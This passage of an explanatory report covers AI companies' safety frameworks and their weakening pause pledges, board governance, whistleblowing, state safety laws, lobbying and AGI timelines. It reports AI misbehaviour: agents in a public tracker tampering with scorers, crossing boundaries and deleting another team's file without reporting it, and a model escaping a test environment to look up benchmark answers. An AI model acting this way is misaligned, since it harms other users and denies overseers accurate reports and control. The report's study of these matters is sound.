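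The rules have sometimes affected what companies did. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone make a biological weapon, so it released the model with stricter filters and security. Eight days earlier, however, it had narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by some of its well-placed staff. Companies have also taken advantage of loose wording. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, called it experimental, and published the first safety document about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, which Google denied.

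Most of the signatories published a safety framework by the deadline, though xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had only a draft and didn't finish it until August 2025. Mistral of France and Z.ai of China, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu, still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, most of them academics, read the evidence and used their own judgement to give letter grades, without fixed weights. The institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall grades and those for three of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling AI at or above human level.

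| Company | Overall grade and score | Safety framework | Existential safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | C- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
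| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The institute is not a neutral examiner. It published the pause letter of 2023, and its panel includes Russell, who signed that letter. A panel of market optimists would have given different grades, particularly for existential safety. Companies also get credit on one indicator for answering the institute's own survey, and on another for endorsing an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe. But these are only two of the 37 indicators, and anyone can check many of the facts behind the grades. For instance, almost no company got a genuinely independent review of its safety tests, and OpenAI disclosed that some outside testing took place only after its own staff had been using the model widely for a while.

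### If a rival goes first

The frameworks now cover more dangers, but the promise to stop has weakened. In its December 2023 framework, OpenAI promised not to release a model whose risk was still above "medium" after safeguards, and to stop developing one whose risk was still above "high". In April 2025 it added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain stricter than the rival's.

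Anthropic's first safety policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind a model's abilities. By October 2024, a footnote allowed it to lower the required safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced the commitment to pause regardless of what rivals did with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what they were doing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping while rivals raced ahead would not help anyone.

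Google DeepMind wrote in its May 2024 safety framework that if safeguards were not ready in time, it would pause release or further development, or add other checks. In February 2025 it added that its use of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar rules. That September it extended the framework to cover manipulation and models that might undermine human control. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Google had nevertheless effectively voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had also backtracked. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings to mean that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

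There is a reasonable case for such clauses when the danger is misuse. If a rival already offers a model that writes working attack code, an attacker refused by one company can use the rival's model instead, so the refusal protects few people. The case is much weaker for loss of control, because every badly controlled system adds to the risk of disaster. If two systems each have an independent 5% chance of escaping control, running both instead of one raises the chance of at least one escape from 5% to 9.75%.

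A conditional promise can also encourage restraint, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's models when each firm can see what the other is doing. But under the companies' frameworks, the firm that wants to relax its safeguards decides whether its rival has behaved badly enough to justify it. Two firms could each use the other's conduct as an excuse, and the least careful developer would then set the standard for everyone. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers accused Anthropic of undermining safety frameworks "across the board" by its retreat.

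The older, unconditional promises may not have constrained the companies much either. As far as the public knows, none of these four companies ever stopped a training run to honour one. A promise to stop only if others do may describe more honestly how a company would behave, but it is poor evidence that companies will limit danger unless a law requires it.

### Boards and trusts

Two of the companies had set up governance structures meant to protect safety when it conflicted with profit. OpenAI began as a non-profit. When it created a profit-making subsidiary in 2019, it capped investors' returns and left control with the non-profit's board, whose duty was to humanity rather than to shareholders.

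On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it, and gave no examples. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many of them were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that deal at risk. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

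The board's motives for dismissing Sam Altman in 2023 are unclear, though people often describe the episode as profit defeating safety. A law firm's review for the new board concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Either way, the directors had the legal power to dismiss him but couldn't make the dismissal last, because most of OpenAI's value lay in its staff and its access to Microsoft's computers, and it could lose both to another company.

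At the end of 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. Former employees and other critics objected, and OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. When OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The restructuring also removed the caps on investors' returns. The non-profit kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

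The attorneys general obtained conditions in return for not opposing the change. The non-profit's safety committee can halt a release, and directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests on questions of safety. OpenAI dropped a limit on profit, but its restraint was no longer purely voluntary, because two public officials gained terms they could enforce.

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and may choose some of its directors, eventually a majority. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the trust works, because trustees who win an argument in private leave no more public evidence than trustees who do nothing. The trust existed when Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause, so the trustees either accepted the change or couldn't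 prevent it.

### The right to warn

Much of what the public knows about broken promises came from employees, and companies have had ways to keep them quiet. In May 2024 *Vox* reported that departing OpenAI staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause about shares, and OpenAI released former employees from the agreement not to criticise it.

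On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published a letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of them anonymously. The signatories argued that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight and that, without government supervision, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave little help because they mainly cover illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

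The letter asked companies to do four things:

- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop punishing critics through their pay or shares;
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent body;
- allow open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets;
- not retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed.

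By June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI among the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had published a whistleblowing policy. A policy doesn't guarantee that whistleblowers are treated well. The index's reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match their policies, and singled out Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Former employees may also have interests of their own, such as a grievance or a job at a rival. But the OpenAI staff who refused to sign the exit agreement expected to lose money by refusing, so the marketing explanation is hard to apply to them.

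### Models that companies held back

Companies have sometimes held back a product without any law requiring it. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed its first open-weight language model in years, and Altman said the company needed more time for safety tests. OpenAI released the model in August.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected organisations. Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in nearly every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks on them without human guidance. A single run could cost less than $50. In June Anthropic publicly released a successor, Fable 5, with more safeguards.

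Anthropic gave up some sales by waiting, though the restriction also brought it publicity and let large customers repair their software first. Both delays were short, and Anthropic's models were well ahead of its rivals' at this kind of hacking. In the models of AI races, restraint is easiest for a company with a comfortable lead, so the case doesn't show what Anthropic would do with a competitor a month behind. Anthropic gave up more when it rejected the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost a contract as a result. It objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Future of Life Institute notes that between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved away from earlier bans on military use.

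A Chinese company supplied an example with numbers attached. On 23 October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, and reported that it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

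| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five sixths of the improvement over K3. Moonshot's stated aim was not to push the limits of what freely available models could do, and the figures fit that aim closely. The uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's model by almost five points, while the released one is almost five points behind it. As with the clauses in the American frameworks, how much Moonshot holds back depends on what a rival has released. If DeepSeek released a stronger hacking model, Moonshot could meet the same aim with fewer cuts.

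The cuts seem to have done Moonshot little harm with ordinary customers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Moonshot did not report a score for the uncut version, so outsiders can't tell whether the cuts reduced any skill that customers pay for. Moonshot may also have wanted to look responsible. Its previous version, K3, had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online, and the White House had accused the company in July of using banned Nvidia chips. Even so, the example counts against the idea that competition prevents companies from sacrificing anything for safety.

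### Whether safety sells

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how AI models behave in safety tests. One test measures how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, or reaching a goal by crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

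The differences between the 20 models are very large:

| Model or group | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

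Small gaps in this ranking mean little, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also has ties to companies it tests. It sells private evaluations to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became head of its safety committee. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but someone without that connection still needs to confirm OpenAI's first place. The same companies don't come out ahead throughout the tracker. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

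The top of the table is consistent with the view that safety helps companies sell their models. OpenAI and Anthropic produced the seven models that cheated least, and both sell agents to businesses, which don't want an agent that deletes a colleague's work or falsely reports that it has finished. Newer models also do better than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less than a third as often as Opus 5, and every Gemini 4 model cheats far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Customers' complaints could have caused this improvement, but companies might also have become better at training in general, without any pressure from buyers.

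The bottom of the table supports the opposite view, because Google and xAI put models on the market that cheated in more than half of the runs. Google's results are especially hard to explain by how much a company cares about safety. Its models cheated in 8.0% to 62.8% of runs, so the same company, with the same framework and researchers, produced both a fairly well-behaved agent and the worst one in the test. "Flash" is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models, and some buyers may accept more cheating for a lower price.

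Customers may also not have known which agents cheated most. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) points out that most public safety data comes from developers' own tests, which makes it hard for customers to compare different companies' agents. Until December, weak demand for honest agents would therefore not have shown that customers were indifferent. If safety attracts customers, the models that cheat most should now lose business customers or improve quickly. If neither happens, customers are tolerating the neglect of safety.

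Either result would apply mainly to harm to buyers because, as Trout pointed out, people who don't buy a model can't stop paying for it. The companies' records are weakest on controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability, which no customer can yet try out and reject. None of the nine companies in the index got more than a D+ for its plans to control such AI.

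## 2024 to mid-2026: safety laws, lobbying money and distrust of governments

People who don't use an AI model but might be harmed by it can't protect themselves by buying a rival's product, so they depend on the developer's conscience or on the law. In 2025 and 2026, three American states passed safety laws for the most capable models, while AI companies and investors spent tens of millions of dollars to influence who would write future laws.

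### California's first attempt

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced a bill called SB 1047. It covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, a definition reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. It also covered a modified copy of such a model if the modification cost more than $10 million. The developer would have had to:

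- write a safety protocol before training, and keep the ability to shut the model down;
- assess before release whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure costing at least $500 million;
- take reasonable care to prevent such harm;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- leave employees free to report dangers.

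If the assessment found an unreasonable risk, the developer could not use the model or offer it to anyone, according to Inside Global Tech. The developer made that judgement itself and did not need a government licence. But the state's attorney general could sue if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat. The fine for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million.

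The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. In August the senator weakened it after advice from the industry, including Anthropic. He dropped a proposed enforcement agency and the penalty of perjury, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of "reasonable care". The Assembly passed the new version 48 to 16, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9.

Both sides had polls in their favour. A research group that favours regulation found about 70% support for the bill in late August, while the California Chamber of Commerce found 28%. The Chamber told respondents that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, though the bill exempted them. The research group mentioned safety tests and liability for catastrophes but no costs. Neither poll measured support among voters who had heard both arguments.

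### Which companies wanted to be bound

Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Investors and researchers were divided too.

| Who | Position | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Against | It would slow innovation, and rules should come from Congress |
| Google | Against | It would hamper innovation |
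| Meta | Against | It would discourage companies from releasing open models |
| Anthropic | Cautiously for, once amended | Its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" |
| Musk, owner of xAI | For | AI needs regulation, like other risky products |
| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, investors in startups | Against | It would burden startups and open models |
| Bengio, Hinton and Russell | For | It was the minimum that effective regulation required |
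| LeCun, then at Meta | Against | It would kill open models |
| Ng | Against | The law should target harmful uses |
| Fei-Fei Li, Stanford computer scientist | Against | It would harm American innovation |

In the simplest version of the capture theory, large developers welcome costly rules because the rules hurt smaller rivals more. Of the five companies likely to train models above the threshold, three fought the bill, and Anthropic came to favor it only after winning changes. Musk endorsed it most clearly, but he was suing OpenAI, and xAI was behind the leading developers, so a law that slowed those developers might have helped him.

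SB 1047 would also have been a poor way to hurt small firms. In *Guide to SB 1047*, thezvi stresses that the law would not have applied to developers who stayed below the cost thresholds, apart from some protection for whistleblowers.

The record better fits another kind of capture, in which companies weaken or block a rule that would bind them. OpenAI's request for federal rules was reasonable in principle, since its models are sold everywhere. But Congress had passed no such rules in the 15 months since Altman asked it for a licensing agency, and SB 1047 was milder than the licensing he had requested. At least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill. Most had little to gain, and some were contradicting their employers.

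### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected to the bill's use of size and cost to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that this threshold would miss small, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would impose strict standards on a large model's most basic functions, even if nobody used the model for high-risk decisions or with sensitive data.

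He was right that training cost is a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable as training gets cheaper. But the obvious remedy, covering more models, would bring in the small developers whom other critics wanted to protect. His point about use makes sense for a model that screens loan applications, because the harm depends on where a bank or employer uses it. It makes less sense for biological weapons, since an attacker can get help from an ordinary chatbot. It fails for loss of control, which could begin inside the developer before anyone else has used the model.

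Newsom also had an economic interest to protect. In his veto message, he pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He sought advice from a group of researchers that included Li, who had campaigned against the bill and whose AI startup had raised $230 million, as Fortune (2024) noted. The bill's sponsor called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", according to GZERO Media.

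### The laws that passed

Li's group recommended in June 2025 that the state focus on transparency. Newsom signed a law of that kind, SB 53, in September, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models above the 10²⁶ threshold. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days. They may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risk. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law defines this as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion in damage.

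SB 53 also requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, so the attorney general can enforce commitments that were voluntary. The company may still change the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. The law would not have stopped Anthropic from weakening its promise to pause, because Anthropic announced and explained the change.

Legislators softened this bill too. A California Assembly analysis lists amendments that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and let companies withhold risk assessments of internally used models from the public. An earlier Assembly analysis describes compulsory outside audits from 2030, which the final law omits. Not every change favoured the companies, since the threshold for catastrophe was lowered from the early version's figure of more than 100 people. A $1 million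 fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company with full duties, and 0.01% for a company with revenue of $10 billion, which may worry more about publicity than about the fine.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has the same revenue threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026 and restored the audit requirement that California had dropped. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

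An audit can catch a company that publishes a good framework and ignores it, while disclosure alone may not. But an auditor who checks a company against its own framework can find it fully compliant even if the framework is weak.

### Sacks accuses Anthropic

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of the technology he was helping to build. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups.

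Amodei answered a week later that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. He added that Anthropic would have preferred a national standard. His argument about startups was stronger than Sacks's, at least for that law. Sacks also ignored the groups that sponsored SB 53, including Encode and Economic Security California Action, and its supporters in the labour movement when he claimed that Anthropic was mainly responsible.

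The suspicion of self-interest is harder to dismiss. SB 53 required a published framework, which Anthropic had had since 2023, so Anthropic had little to change, and the law may have embarrassed less prepared rivals. An advantage of this kind is one of the signs of a bootlegger that Yandle described. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had frameworks too, so the advantage can't have been large. The law is also less strict for newcomers than for established firms, which is the opposite of another sign Yandle described.

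The accusation later widened when Crozier (2026) reported, in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, that allies of the company were backing organisations that warn about AI. Such organisations should count as fewer independent sources than they appear to be, though their arguments still need an answer.

### Attempts to override the states

While the states were legislating, the industry's allies in Washington tried to stop them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, after Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the opposition to it. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed later that year.

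President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from some states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so overriding these laws still depended on judges or Congress. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome.

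A good argument for one national rule is that developers sell the same model in every state, and reporting the same incident to California within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours adds nothing to safety. California used similar reasoning when SB 53 overrode its cities' AI rules. But the 2025 ban would have removed state laws without replacing them with a national one. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) reported that Public First Action, a campaign group that Anthropic funds, opposed pre-emption unless it came with a strong federal standard. The group's opponents also wanted a federal standard, but a light one. The two sides disagreed mostly about how strict the rules should be, and each preferred whichever level of government was more likely to agree with it.

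### Election money

Both sides used super PACs to pursue their dispute in the 2026 congressional elections. These political committees can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describe the donations below.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
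|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Some large donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Dario Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic, $40 million to the linked non-profit, Public First Action |
| Spent on Alex Bores in New York | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

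Anthropic (2026) stipulated that Public First Action could not use the company's $40 million to influence the election of any candidate. But money for public education frees other donors' money for elections, which weakens the restriction. The group did have other donors. By the end of June, when Anthropic had given $20 million, the group said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

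In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, White (2026) calculated from official filings that super PACs concerned with AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it on Bores, according to Sledge's figures. Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, lost the Democratic primary in June. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally by defeating Bores.

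After that the networks grew cautious. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest expense in the November elections was supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. It spent $4.8 million on her by Stan's count, while *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a figure of nearly $4.1 million. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Public First spent $600,000 against a Colorado congressman who lost his seat, but a Republican it had supported with $960,000 in an Alabama primary lost in November.

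Opponents of regulation did not get what they paid for, and Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was not working. But the results are weak evidence that voters wanted safety laws. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress, and a *Fortune* tally of the closest races, cited by Stan, found that most of the Republicans backed by either side of the fight over regulation lost. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, but someone who votes against a data centre because of electricity bills may have no opinion about audits.

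### What people assume about governments

Economists usually say the government should correct an externality by making the firm bear the cost. This treats the state as a neutral corrector, and someone who accepts that view will favour compulsory tests, audits and a power to block dangerous models. California's legislature acted roughly like such a corrector when it passed SB 1047 against the wishes of most of the companies the bill would have regulated.

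Someone who thinks industry has captured the state will point instead to the veto and the tenfold cut in SB 53's fines, and should prefer laws that leave little to negotiate in private. Such laws would have fixed thresholds, protect whistleblowers, let victims sue, and use inspectors the companies don't pay. But capture has limits, since the industry lost the moratorium vote almost unanimously and Illinois adopted the audits that California had abandoned.

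A more radical view is that the state is a rival or a threat and wants powerful AI for its own purposes. This view supports strict limits on officials: written standards, quick appeals to a court, bans on AI surveillance, and open models that no ministry can switch off. It is also a reason to oppose licensing, even if the companies are reckless.

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic tests that view. Early in 2026, after Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label usually meant for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Any buyer may turn down a supplier's terms, but the designation also restricted other contractors' use of Anthropic's models in their military work.

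The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation under the other law. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That reasoning is awkward for safety law, because SB 1047 would have required developers to keep considerable influence over their models, including the ability to shut them down.

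The case is strong evidence that a government may punish a company for refusing to loosen a restriction. It is weaker evidence about regulators in general, because the Pentagon was acting as a customer with military aims and one court ruled against the government. An independent agency with published standards might behave better. But Anthropic itself wants the federal government to be able to slow or block models, and anyone who supports this has to explain what would stop officials from using that power as leverage in an unrelated dispute.

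### The race with China

Even officials who want to protect the public may accept more risk if they believe they are racing another country. They usually argue that the first country to build human-level AI or superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage, that China will keep going if the United States slows down, that safety rules slow American companies, and that losing to China would be worse than the danger the rules prevent.

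A government that is racing another country is no longer a neutral regulator, and it can reject a good safety rule. In an invented example, an official counts a disaster as a loss of 100 and losing the race as a loss of 50. A safety rule cuts the chance of disaster by 4 percentage points, an expected gain of 4, but raises the chance of losing the race by 10 points, an expected loss of 5. The official rejects the rule, even after counting the harm to the whole country, which a company would not do. If both countries adopted the rule, neither would fall behind and each would be at least 4 better off.

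Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find this outlook in Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and in a congressional commission's call for a project modelled on the Manhattan Project. They argue that the United States might lose the race, that fear of a sudden shift in power could start a war, and that the winner might lose control of the AI it had built. They also argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American rush to build it could prompt China to start racing too.

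Their answer would be less convincing if China were already racing, because restraint by one side would then give up a lead and might not improve safety much. Whether or not China is racing, the argument about China applies only to rules that slow development. Publishing a framework and reporting incidents slows it very little, so competition with China is a poor reason to oppose SB 53, though a better reason to oppose a long pause.

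Meta and Anthropic both see the American lead in AI as fragile, but they recommend different policies, and each would gain from its own recommendations. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg calls for measures that speed up American innovation and slow rivals abroad. Anthropic, which calls the lead "tenuous", wants the government to tighten export controls on chips and stop foreign firms from training on American models' outputs.

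### The case against strict rules

The best case against strict rules begins with fixed costs, and even someone who thinks AI is dangerous could make it. Exempting small developers protects them only until they grow. Suppose tests, audits and waiting periods cost $20 million a year, and the law applies once revenue reaches $500 million. A company with a 4% profit margin would lose all its profit on reaching that threshold, so it might stop growing or sell itself to a larger rival. Legislators can soften this effect by phasing in the duties.

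Strict rules also work badly for open-weight models, because a developer can't control what strangers do with downloaded copies. After open-source developers complained, the sponsor of SB 1047 narrowed the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Developers would still have had to take reasonable care against harm from modified copies, and a cautious lawyer might have advised Meta not to release its models. Startups exempt from the bill would then have lost models they build on. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor and co-founder of Creative Commons, instead thought the bill would make open models safer and therefore more popular with developers.

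Together these effects could concentrate power. If only a few companies can afford to comply, and none of them dares to publish a model, everyone else has to rent AI from firms that need officials' approval. A government could then put pressure on millions of users through a few executives. Something similar happened in June 2026, when export controls led Anthropic to cut off every user of two models. Anyone running a downloaded model would have kept access. A licensing system could therefore reduce the danger from AI that nobody controls while increasing the danger from AI that only a government and its favoured companies control.

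This is a serious argument against licences that depend on officials' discretion. It is much weaker against the laws that California and New York passed, which spare small companies and leave the decision to release a model with its developer. People who make the argument also tend to assume that power would stay dispersed without strict rules, but even then few companies could afford to train a frontier model. Letting people download models is also risky, because nobody can take back one that turns out to help a novice make a biological weapon. How much freedom is worth giving up to prevent that depends on how soon such models are likely to arrive and how much damage they could do.

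## 2025 and 2026: whether human-level AI is close enough to act on

Informed people disagree by decades about how soon dangerous models will probably arrive. In April 2025 two groups published opposite forecasts within two weeks of each other. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a world in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI would transform the economy over decades. They used "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet.

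### The forecast for 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, runs the AI Futures Project. His group expects a modern form of I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. A company first gets AI that can do all its programming, then AI that can also choose and run experiments better than its best researchers. These systems design their successors, so each generation takes less time to arrive than the last. The group's scenario, *AI 2027*, has one ending in which companies race and another in which they slow down. The group described it as an attempt at accurate prediction and said it was not a recommendation.

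Their forecast has since moved later and then earlier. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than before, largely because the group expected AI to help less with research in the meantime. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's midpoint for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change.

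On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. With AI at roughly this level, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

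The group has also checked its earlier predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, a figure they raised to about 75% in July 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, they had expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted.

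### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The November revision depends mainly on one study, for which METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR published its estimates on 5 November, and a Chinese news article, 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports the figures. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on a score that combines many tests. Since October 2025 they have gained about 29 points a year, or 1.9 times as many. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about how hard the tests are give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI.

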